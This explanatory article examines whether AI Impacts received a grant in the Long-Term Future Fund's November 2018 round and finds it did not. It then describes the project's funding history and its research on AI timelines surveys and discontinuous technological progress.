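# AI Impacts and the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 grant round

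## AI Impacts was not among the recipients of the November 2018 round

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pooled donation fund that made grants meant to improve the long-run future, many of them for work on AI safety. In November 2018 its managers awarded $95,500 to five recipients. AI Impacts, a small research project in Berkeley, California, on when and how advanced AI will arrive, was not one of them. EA Funds' payout report, *November 2018* (2018), lists the recipients, the amounts and the managers' reasons, and it does not support the claim that AI Impacts received about $10,000 in that round. The round's only $10,000 grant went to Ought, a different nonprofit.

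### The fund, its host and AI Impacts

The LTFF was one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in the UK and the US, built the platform in early 2017 while taking part in Y Combinator, a programme for start-up companies. Donors picked a fund, and its managers decided which organisations and people received the money. CEA's *EA Funds* (2018), an update from August of that year, says that many people set up a recurring donation and then rarely review it. CEA also wanted a few specialists to research grants so that donors would not each have to.

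The platform left CEA in 2020, according to EA Funds. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) announced a plan to reunite the two. The LTFF no longer exists; its last managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (Long-Term Future Fund) that they had decided to step back and that closing the fund was the right way to honour donors' trust in them. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

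Katja Grace ran AI Impacts in 2018. According to a donation page for the project, *AI Impacts*, it aims to improve understanding of the likely effects of human-level AI. Its intended readers are AI researchers, philanthropists who fund AI research, and policy-makers whose decisions may depend on what they expect from the technology. Some of the project's money came through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a larger AI safety nonprofit in the same city. This included a $50,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. MIRI's role matters here because it received a grant in the November 2018 round.

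### A new team in 2018

The five people who chose the November grants had managed the LTFF for about a month. Until that summer the fund had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, whose main job was making grants at Open Philanthropy. Between the platform's launch and July 2018 the fund made one grant, of $14,838, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

Critics on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, complained that the fund was holding its money in cash, that nobody had published a schedule for spending it, and that the unspent balance had passed $1 million. They also said the fund's web page, which described a manager with a record of backing newer organisations, did not match Beckstead's plans. He had told donors in April 2018 that he lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals from small projects and expected to support organisations he already knew.

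In an explanation that CEA published in August, Beckstead said the original idea had not worked out. He was supposed to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but couldn't make through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's budget in these areas then grew faster than he expected, so he came across fewer such grants. He and CEA agreed that he would leave after a final set of grants in July 2018. Those grants totaled $917,002, more than half of it for MIRI, and Beckstead meant them to use up all the money available to him. This largely explains why his successors had so little to give away four months later.

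The criticism's role in the change is less clear than the order of events suggests. Beckstead told CEA around April that he was interested in stepping down, and CEA began looking for successors in late May, before some of the sharpest complaints appeared. CEA wrote that it had known about the problems and regretted not being more open about them. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* presented the new managers on 27 October 2018, and a forum user asked for some recognition that the community had foreseen these problems long before. The reply accepted that feedback from donors and the community had inspired the changes "to a large degree".

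Matt Fallshaw chaired the new LTFF team, whose other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. CEA hoped that a team would put more total effort into finding and vetting grants, draw on wider personal networks and explain its decisions in more detail. CEA also set a fixed schedule of three rounds a year, in November, February and June, so the first deadline was only weeks away.

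### The five grants

The managers divided the round almost evenly, with $45,500 for new or smaller projects and $50,000 for established organisations.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount (USD) |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | AI safety summer school | 21,000 |
| Ozzie Gooen | Online forecasting community | 20,000 |
| Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco | AI Safety Unconference | about 4,500 |
| MIRI | AI alignment research | 40,000 |
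| Ought | AI alignment in real-world applications | 10,000 |
| Total | | 95,500 |

Kulveit's grant paid for the second year of a summer school that introduced potential researchers to technical problems in AI safety. The managers thought the first year had gone well, based on public materials and some managers' private knowledge of the participants. They believed such events are valuable when the intellectual content, participants and logistics are all good, and were confident enough on those points to give Kulveit the full amount he requested.

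Gooen wanted to build an online community of forecasters, researchers and data scientists who would predict things of interest to effective altruists. His sample questions included how many Google searches for "reinforcement learning" there would be in 2020, and how many people would change their career plans that year because of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Organisations could use the forecasts to set priorities. The managers pointed to Gooen's earlier work on Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain quantities, and to conversations some of them had had with him. The $20,000 covered basic setup and initial testing. This was the closest of the five projects to the work of AI Impacts, since both involve forecasting, but it was Gooen's own project and covered a much broader range of questions.

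The smallest grant, 6,000 Canadian dollars, went to an unconference, a meeting where the participants set the programme. Lummis and DiMarco planned it for the last day of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to bring together AI researchers with and without a background in safety. The managers judged it on much the same grounds as the summer school. They had dealt directly with some of the organisers and thought well of the alignment organisations taking part. The organisers had not yet decided whether to hold the event, so the grant was conditional on it going ahead.

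The managers briefly justified the grant to MIRI by calling its research "one promising approach to AI alignment research" and citing MIRI's statement that it could put more money to productive use. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Outsiders had little recent work with which to check whether MIRI's approach was promising, since MIRI published almost nothing in 2018 and announced in November that it would keep most of its results internal by default. The grant was less than one per cent of the roughly $4.8 million MIRI expected to spend in 2019. Fallshaw was splitting his time between MIRI and his home in Melbourne when he became chair, and the managers did not explain in the payout report how the team handled that connection.

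The managers based the $40,000 grant to MIRI on its own research directions and fundraiser. Nothing in their reasoning suggests that any of the money was meant for AI Impacts, even though MIRI also handled AI Impacts' funds.

### Why Ought received $10,000

Ought was a nonprofit that aimed to use ideas from AI alignment in real applications. It researched factored cognition, the attempt to answer a hard question by splitting it into small tasks that people or machines can do separately.

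EA Funds published four considerations behind the grant. The managers found Ought's approach interesting and worth trying, and they thought it had a strong team. They also understood that hiring limited Ought's growth more than money did, which is why they kept the grant small. Finally, they wanted the grant to show other applicants and donors "the type of organization we are likely to fund in the future".

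The managers funded Ought, which was not short of money, and turned away projects that were, because their own time was limited. They could assess Ought quickly, whereas many of the unknown projects needed an investigation that they could not finish by the end of November.

Ought's finances at the time fit their view. Open Philanthropy had begun supporting it in May 2018 and in 2019 granted it $1,000,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020). The LTFF funded Ought again in its next round, with a larger grant of $50,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) gives largely the same reasoning as before, but adds that Ought got almost all its money from two funders and wanted to add others.

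### How the recipients fared

There is little public evidence on the results of these five grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds together, mostly through brief searches of Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site. Of the 23 grants he assessed, he judged that 11 had done as well as expected or better and six had fallen short. He found very little information on the other six but did not treat this as a sign of failure, because some grantees turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

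Sempere kept the individual verdicts private because a negative review could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, and could do so unfairly if he was wrong. Both worked examples he published are from April 2019. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, over a perceived conflict of interest. Gooen suggested the review and received grants in both rounds, so his grants may be among the five, but Sempere does not identify them.

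In April 2019 the fund made further grants to four of the five recipients: $70,000 to Gooen, $50,000 each to MIRI and Ought, and $10,000 to Lummis. This suggests the managers were still confident in them, though five months was too short for most of the projects to have shown much.

### Checking the record

The amounts leave no room for a sixth recipient:

21,000 + 20,000 + 4,500 + 40,000 + 10,000 = 95,500

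An extra $10,000 for AI Impacts would have brought the total to $105,500. Only the conversion from Canadian dollars is approximate, and rounding it could change the total by a few dollars at most.

The managers also posted their decisions on the EA Forum, in *November 2018* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018), with the same total and reasons. The forum post gives the payout date as 29 November, while the EA Funds website gives 30 November. The website's header also lists four grantees, although the text below it describes five grants. Somebody may have left out the unconference because it might not take place, but the stated total includes its $4,500, and a miscount is just as likely. A missing grant to AI Impacts would bring the number of grantees to six, so a count of four does not support the claim that AI Impacts received one.

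An anonymously maintained public spreadsheet of EA Funds payouts from March 2017 to February 2021 has the same five entries for the LTFF in November 2018, with identical amounts. It also covers the other funds, and lists no $10,000 grant to AI Impacts from any of them that month that could have been mistaken for an LTFF grant. The fund for effective altruism organisations, then called the EA Meta Fund, made two $10,000 grants in November 2018, but they went to Raising for Effective Giving and Let's Fund. The only entry for AI Impacts is the $75,000 that the LTFF gave it in 2020.

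The EA Forum's reference entry on the project, *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, also puts the project's total from EA Funds at $75,000 as of July 2022, citing the fund's September 2020 report. A $10,000 grant in 2018 would have made the total $85,000. These checks are not fully independent, since the forum entry relies on EA Funds' own reporting and the spreadsheet may well do the same, so both could repeat an omission by EA Funds. But the total in the original report would then also have to be wrong, and there is no sign that it is.

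### A short and hurried round

AI Impacts' absence from the list is weak evidence of what the managers thought of it. They wanted to finish before the "giving season", the weeks around the end of the year when many people donate, so they ran a very short application process. More than 50 smaller projects applied. EA Funds reported that the managers would have been interested in giving these projects about $250,000 in total, more than five times what the projects received.

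The managers were short of time as well as money. The fund had about $120,000 available, which could not have covered $250,000 of small grants, let alone grants to MIRI and Ought as well. But the managers left roughly $24,500 unspent because they had no time to properly evaluate many applications that looked promising. They said they might ask some of the applicants to reapply. The fund therefore had enough money left for a $10,000 grant to AI Impacts, and a project could go unfunded in this round without the managers having decided against it.

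The managers expected later rounds to be larger. They guessed that applications of similar quality would arrive every three months and would justify about $800,000 a year for smaller projects. If these made up 40 per cent of the fund's giving and established organisations the rest, the LTFF could sensibly distribute about $2 million a year. A commenter on the post by Zhu and colleagues put the funding gap for small and new long-term projects at more than $1 million. The commenter argued that large, established organisations mostly struggled to hire and to grow safely, while small, unproven ones lacked money, advisers and connections. One of the fund's managers largely agreed, but was comfortable with the LTFF giving only about $1 million to small projects in its existing form. Beyond that amount, the manager preferred that other funders step in or that the fund change its structure.

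The managers did not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, and no known source says whether AI Impacts applied.

The origin of the mistaken claim is also unknown, and the two explanations given here are guesses. Somebody may have attributed Ought's $10,000 grant to AI Impacts, since both were small nonprofits working on advanced AI and both received LTFF funding at some point. A gift to AI Impacts from Adam Gleave, who had won a donor lottery, could also have caused confusion. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes.

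## How AI Impacts was funded in 2018, and the fund's grant of 2020

AI Impacts ended 2018 with just over $400,000. It spent about $90,000 that year on two part-time employees, and planned to hire several more people and spend about $360,000 in 2019. The project gave these figures to a pseudonymous reviewer, who published a comparison of AI safety organisations for donors in December 2018.

Its runway, the time it could keep working on the money it already had, depended on whether the hiring went ahead:

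At the 2018 rate: 400,000 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 4.4 years

At the planned 2019 rate: 400,000 ÷ 360,000 ≈ 1.1 years

A $10,000 grant from the LTFF would have equalled 11 per cent of AI Impacts' 2018 spending, enough for about 40 days of work. Under the 2019 plan, it would have lasted ten days.

The reviewer thought a year's reserve was usually enough, since it gives a charity time to raise more. The reviewer also worried that charities with much larger reserves no longer need to convince donors of their value. By that standard, AI Impacts had just about enough money, but a project about to hire several people might reasonably want more than thirteen months' worth.

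The reviewer estimated that Ought, which did receive $10,000, had about half a year of expenses in reserve and a 2019 budget of around $1 million. At that rate, the LTFF's grant paid for less than four days of its work. Ought had applied to Open Philanthropy for a renewal and expected to have room for more money even after that. The LTFF's managers may have been right that hiring limited Ought more than money did, but on these figures Ought still needed money sooner than AI Impacts did.

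### Donors before 2020

Open Philanthropy was the largest recorded donor to AI Impacts before 2020. It gave the project $32,000 in December 2016 and granted it another $100,000 over two years in June 2018. Spread evenly, the second grant came to $50,000 a year, more than half of what the project spent in 2018 but only about a seventh of what it planned to spend in 2019. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for work on strategic questions about potential risks from advanced AI. It published no assessment of the project's earlier work alongside the grant.

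AI Impacts also lists four earlier supporters, without amounts or dates: CEA, the computer hardware company Fathom Computing, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. The last two were nonprofit and academic groups concerned with risks to humanity's future. The mention of CEA could be another source of the mistaken claim about November 2018, because CEA ran EA Funds at the time. But AI Impacts may be crediting CEA for the LTFF's 2020 grant, since CEA still ran EA Funds then, or for a separate gift.

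Open Philanthropy's $100,000 went through MIRI, which acted as AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project that isn't a registered charity. AI Impacts asks donors who send a cheque to MIRI to write "For AI Impacts" on it so that MIRI knows where to direct the money. In a newsletter, MIRI (2024) gave AI Impacts as an example of an independent group with restricted funding, meaning money set aside for that group alone. This makes it even less likely that any of the LTFF's November 2018 grant to MIRI reached AI Impacts.

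### Adam Gleave's gift

Another donor was Adam Gleave, who won the $100,000 donor lottery of 2017–18, according to *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery*. Gleave (2018) explained his choice of recipients in *2017 donor lottery report*, which he wrote mainly for other donors and published on 12 November 2018, less than three weeks before the LTFF announced its grants. He said that several of the organisations he had chosen "still have substantial funding gaps". The December reviewer, who had read the report, said that Gleave was impressed by AI Impacts' work but sceptical that the project could grow.

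According to Sempere (2021), in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, the money went to four organisations: AI Impacts; ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; and Wild-Animal Suffering Research. Sempere does not break down the amounts, but singles out ALLFED as having received a substantial boost in money and status.

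Sempere estimated that the four gifts together were worth between half a "particularly valuable" research paper and four such papers, but warned readers not to take his figures too seriously. He assumed an output per new employee several times higher than the one he calculated for an established AI safety organisation in the same article. He thought the gap might be real, because ALLFED was young and growing. His estimate is therefore very weak evidence of what AI Impacts did with its share.

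Open Philanthropy's two grants and Gleave's entire prize add up to $232,000. Even if AI Impacts had received all of that and spent none of it, at least $168,000 of its $400,000 reserve must have come from other donors.

### The LTFF's $75,000 grant

The LTFF gave AI Impacts $75,000 in its July 2020 round, nearly two years after the round in which the project supposedly received $10,000. This grant came soon after Open Philanthropy's two-year 2018 grant ended. The LTFF's *September 2020* (2020), a payout report dated 4 September, lists twelve grants worth $394,200. AI Impacts and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, received the two largest, at $75,000 each.

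Gleave had by then become one of the fund's managers, and he wrote the case for AI Impacts. He said much of its research answered questions that were "fairly obvious to look into" but that, surprisingly, nobody else had studied. He thought this was partly because AI Impacts often summarised existing sources and combined several disciplines, and universities reward researchers too little for either. He added that choosing the right questions took considerable skill and familiarity with AI research.

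As evidence that the work mattered, Gleave said it had influenced his own view of how and when advanced AI would develop, and that researchers he worked with often cited it in conversation. He pointed to a recent series of interviews about why AI might turn out to be beneficial "by default", and a recent collection of cases of discontinuous progress, which are sudden technological advances equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. He expected such research to help funders decide which projects to support and when, and help researchers choose what to work on.

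This is reasonable evidence that AI Impacts was useful to people close to Gleave, but weak evidence of wider influence. He did not name a funder that had changed a grant or a researcher who had changed direction because of the project's work. He had also already given the project money, which gave him a stake in the judgement. The fund's report praised his donor lottery write-up when introducing him as a manager, but he did not mention the gift in his argument for the grant.

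If nobody else had studied these questions, academic incentives may well be the reason. But other researchers may have considered some of the questions and decided that the available data could not answer them, in which case studying them would be less valuable. Gleave did not discuss this possibility. He also did not say what AI Impacts would do with an extra $75,000 that it could not do otherwise, or return to his doubt about whether the project could grow.

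Elsewhere in the same report, Oliver Habryka discussed risks more openly. He thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that a grant for AI safety videos was bad, because growing the field quickly might be harmful. He also thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that he would change his mind about how much good grants like the one to CHAI would do. Gleave gave no such figures for AI Impacts and listed no weaknesses.

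### The "fair share" rule

The managers set the grant at about one fifth of AI Impacts' budget, which implies a budget of roughly $375,000:

75,000 ÷ 0.2 = 375,000

This is close to the $360,000 that AI Impacts had planned to spend in 2019, which suggests that the project had reached about the size it aimed for, despite Gleave's doubts. However, a budget does not show how much the project actually spent or how much more research it produced.

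Gleave explained that the LTFF often tried to pay a "fair share" when it funded established organisations. The fund estimates what share of the money in its field it provides, then pays about the same share of the organisation's budget. For example, a fund that provides a tenth of the money would cover a tenth of the budget. If other funders do the same, together they can pay for the organisation without each waiting to see what the others will do. Gleave also wanted organisations to have several sources of money, so that losing one would not put them in financial trouble.

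It is unclear how the rule led to one fifth in this case, because Gleave did not say how large he thought the LTFF's share of the field was. One fifth looks far too high as a share of all AI safety funding, since the fund paid out about $4.2 million in total between March 2017 and February 2021, less than MIRI alone expected to spend in 2019. It might be right for a narrower group, such as funders of small research projects, but the report does not define the group.

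Because of the rule, the size of a grant also doesn't measure how good the managers think the project is. Gleave did not expect "sharply diminishing returns" and thought more money for AI Impacts would probably still be valuable, which would have been a reason to give more than $75,000. The fund stopped at that amount because of its policy on shares, and other donors could reasonably have read the report as an invitation to add to the grant.

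If the managers had paid for one fifth of AI Impacts' planned budget in November 2018, the grant would have been $72,000, more than the $45,500 they gave to all new and smaller projects in that round.

### Bergal's recusal

Asya Bergal, who joined the LTFF's management at the same time as Gleave, worked for AI Impacts as a contractor. She recused herself from the discussion of the grant and the vote on it. Gleave did the same for CHAI, where he was a PhD student.

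The recusals kept both new managers out of decisions in which they had a direct interest, but some connections remained. The July 2020 round was Bergal's trial as a manager, so her colleagues were assessing her for a permanent place while they considered a grant to her employer. When they announced her appointment, they cited her research at AI Impacts as one of her strengths. The grants to the two new managers' organisations totalled $150,000, or 38 per cent of the money in the report.

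None of this shows that either grant was a mistake. AI safety was a small field in 2020, and the fund would have struggled to find managers who understood it but had no ties to possible recipients. Habryka, who wrote the case for CHAI, was openly unsure about its future. Still, some donors had asked how the fund dealt with conflicts of interest, and EA Funds said it was writing a policy with stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances.

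### Grants to Tegan McCaslin

The LTFF also supported Tegan McCaslin, a former AI Impacts researcher, but her grants did not go to the project. At AI Impacts, McCaslin had written about the total length of the signal-carrying fibres in the human brain, which may matter for estimating how much computing hardware would match a brain. She had left by the time the fund gave her $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019).

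Habryka recommended the grant mainly to give McCaslin time to find the right place to work. He argued that it was cheaper to help someone who had shown skill and earned trust than to find and train a newcomer. Low salaries in the field also left people with few savings when a job did not work out, and he worried that they would have to put short-term income ahead of learning and research. He liked the little he had read of her work but said it was not why he recommended the grant. If she applied again for solo research after six months, he wanted to look at it much more closely.

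The fund gave McCaslin a second grant, of $40,000, in its November 2019 round, bringing her total to $70,000. That is almost as much as AI Impacts received in 2020. Both grants went to McCaslin personally, for work she did after leaving AI Impacts, so they do not belong in the project's total.

### Later funders

Other funders soon gave AI Impacts much more than the LTFF had. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry, the project had received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors, and $250,000 from the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The LTFF's $75,000 was about 8 per cent of the money listed there. The earliest Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendation cited in the entry is from late 2019, a few months before AI Impacts' 2018 reserve would have run out at the planned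 rate of spending.

The entry lists Open Philanthropy's total as just over $180,000. That matches its first three grants but omits a larger one from June 2022, so the entry was slightly out of date. However, a delay of a few weeks would not explain a missing LTFF grant from 2018.

Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts six grants totaling $1,511,893 between 2016 and 2023. Almost two thirds of the money came from two grants in August 2023, one of which paid for a survey of experts on progress in AI. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts*, part of an online database of grants, records the August 2023 date.

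| Date | Funder | Purpose | Amount (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | General support | 32,000 |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | General support over two years | 100,000 |
| September 2020 | LTFF | Research on the future of AI | 75,000 |
| November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | General support | 50,000 |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | General support | 364,893 |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | General support | 620,000 |
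| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Expert survey | 345,000 |

The LTFF does not appear to have funded AI Impacts again. The EA Forum's entry lists no further funding from EA Funds as of July 2022, and AI Impacts does not name the LTFF or EA Funds among its current supporters.

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, give AI Impacts $112,000 for general support, and that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give it $239,000 for the same purpose. The total, $351,000, is slightly less than the project had planned to spend in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. MIRI was to receive the money on the project's behalf, as it had in 2018.

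It is difficult to estimate a runway for 2025 or 2026 from this. AI Impacts' outdated appeal for donations still describes the project as "not fully funded through 2023". The same page says that new work on AI Impacts now takes place at MIRI, so the project may no longer have the costs of a separate organisation.

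## What AI Impacts produced

The November 2018 round paid for none of AI Impacts' research. AI Impacts ran its first large survey before the LTFF existed. The fund's 2020 grant came after much of the work described here, and other donors paid for the later surveys.

AI Impacts estimated when AI would match people at every kind of work, mainly by asking AI researchers. It also studied the history of other technologies to judge how likely a sudden jump in AI progress was.

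### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues from AI Impacts, Oxford and Yale surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 took part, a response rate of 21 per cent. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three estimates, for example a 10 per cent chance within 15 years, 50 per cent within 40 and 90 per cent within 100. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent in 2025 and 50 per cent in 2061, 45 years after the survey.

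The team asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This group's forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2138, 122 years later. The two dates should be close, since machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023, wrote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they did not know what caused the gap. They pointed to two differences in the later questionnaires. People asked about occupations had to give dates for particular jobs first, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away, but nobody has shown that this explains a gap of more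 than 70 years.

The way the team asked for probabilities also changed the answers. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years ("When will there be a 50 per cent chance?"). The others received fixed years and supplied the probabilities ("How likely is it within 25 years?"). People given fixed years consistently made later forecasts. In 2023, their forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence after 34 years, compared with 17 years for people given fixed probabilities. Psychologists had seen this effect before, but research gave no clear guidance on which wording produced better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. There is no particular reason to think the average is more accurate than either.

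Respondents also disagreed widely. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Forecasts did not clearly differ by citation count or seniority, which is reassuring because non-respondents had more citations on average than respondents.

### Research from around 2018

Grace's main publication of 2018 was a review of eleven arguments that advanced AI would arrive through a sudden jump. One argument is that humans achieved far more than other apes after a fairly short period of biological change, so a small improvement in AI might have similarly large effects. Grace replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, so the human case is weak evidence about a field whose researchers deliberately work towards useful abilities. Another argument is that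 AI will improve AI research, which will produce better AI, and so on. She answered that feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else.

None of the eleven arguments persuaded her that a jump was much more likely in AI than in other technologies, though she treated the question as open. Her conclusion relied heavily on how often other technologies jump, which AI Impacts was studying separately.

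AI Impacts also estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain's computing power at about the cost of human labour. It gave a 30 per cent chance that such hardware already existed, a 45 per cent chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25 per cent chance that it would come later. The range was wide largely because nobody knew how much computation a brain performs. The estimate also covered only hardware, and researchers could have enough computing power years before they had software that used it well.

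Tegan McCaslin's work on nerve fibres addressed part of that uncertainty. Using published anatomical figures, she estimated that the human brain contains roughly 850,000 kilometres of them, most of it in short local connections. Computers spend much of their time and energy moving data, so comparing them with brains by calculations alone could be misleading. Fibre length roughly indicates how much communication the brain supports, but not how much of it a machine would have to reproduce to think as well as a person.

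### Jumps in other technologies

The study of discontinuous progress was AI Impacts' largest historical project. Researchers chose a measure of a technology, such as the longest bridge span, and worked out how fast it had been improving. They then calculated how far each new record exceeded the trend and divided the excess by the earlier yearly rate. This gave the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

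The George Washington Bridge in New York is one of the cases AI Impacts identified. A simplified calculation for suspension bridges uses three record spans: the Brooklyn Bridge (486 metres, 1883), the Ambassador Bridge (564 metres, 1929) and the George Washington Bridge (1,067 metres, 1931).

Earlier rate: (564 − 486) ÷ (1929 − 1883) ≈ 1.7 metres a year

Expected record in 1931: 564 + 2 × 1.7 ≈ 567 metres

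Size of the jump: (1,067 − 567) ÷ 1.7 ≈ 294 years

The same three bridges give a jump of about 195 years if the assumed trend is growth in span by a constant percentage each year instead of a constant number of metres. AI Impacts used more data, so its figure may differ from both estimates.

By 2020 the researchers had found ten events that clearly exceeded 100 years of earlier progress on at least one measure, including the bridge, the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. They also found many events that were smaller or less certain.

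The pseudonymous reviewer of December 2018 had objected that an early version of the list did not show which cases AI Impacts had examined and rejected, so readers could not tell whether jumps were common or the researchers had collected only the striking ones. AI Impacts mostly addressed this objection in the later write-up, which covered trends both with and without large jumps. It also separately listed suggestions it had not fully investigated.

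About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, but the researchers had often picked a trend because somebody suspected that it contained one, so the share among technologies chosen at random would probably be much lower. The study shows that large jumps happen and gives a rough upper limit on how common they are, but it cannot show whether AI resembles the technologies that had them.

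For the interviews Gleave cited, AI Impacts spoke with several researchers who were fairly optimistic that AI would turn out well without an extraordinary effort to make it safe. A common reason was that they expected AI to develop gradually, and people to notice and fix problems along the way. AI Impacts chose these researchers for their optimism, so the interviews explain their point of view but can't be used to estimate how many researchers shared it.

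### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace's team repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 they invited authors from six conferences and journals, found about 20,000 email addresses and offered each participant $50.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
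| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every job | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. Inviting authors from more conferences explains little of the change, because in 2023 authors from the original and new conferences gave almost the same date.

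Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, and the average date moved only one year earlier, with 11 tasks moving later. This suggests that researchers did not base their forecasts for the distant goal on their forecasts for the steps towards it.

The 2023 survey became best known for its results on risk. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 38 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. But 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

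### Criticisms of the surveys

The results appeared in January 2024 in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and many headlines focused on the 5 per cent figure. Critical responses included Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In October 2025, Grace answered the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Some object that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. Grace replied that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so committed safety researchers cannot have produced that figure on their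 own.

Eighty-five per cent of the people contacted never answered, and nobody knows their opinions. The team compared respondents with non-respondents on public information such as gender, region and citations, but researchers who are alike in these respects can still disagree about AI risk. In 2024 the team asked people who declined to take part to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

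Selection could also affect the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. These researchers might expect progress sooner than other experts do.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reached a different conclusion about researchers' worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, presented the answers as evidence that most were not concerned about an existential threat. Grace, responding to an earlier version, pointed out that the survey had a response rate of 4 per cent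 and excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. A researcher can believe there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already happening. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

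Critics have also asked whether "5 per cent" means much when people are unused to judging small probabilities. In another study, members of the public lowered their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of nearly a million after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace argued that a person who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but nobody has tested whether AI researchers would also lower their answers after seeing such examples.

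Grace also accepted that the questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so "a 5 per cent chance of extinction" overstates what respondents were asked. She said respondents' forecasts were often inconsistent and should be treated as rough estimates. In her view, the surveys are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, which requires much less accuracy than forecasting a date.

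The choice of statistical method adds further uncertainty to the dates. Adamczewski (2024) examined this for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Analysts must judge what shape of curve to fit to each person's three answers and how to combine the curves. AI Impacts released his code with the report, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so others can try different choices on the same data.

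### How the forecasts compare with AI in 2026

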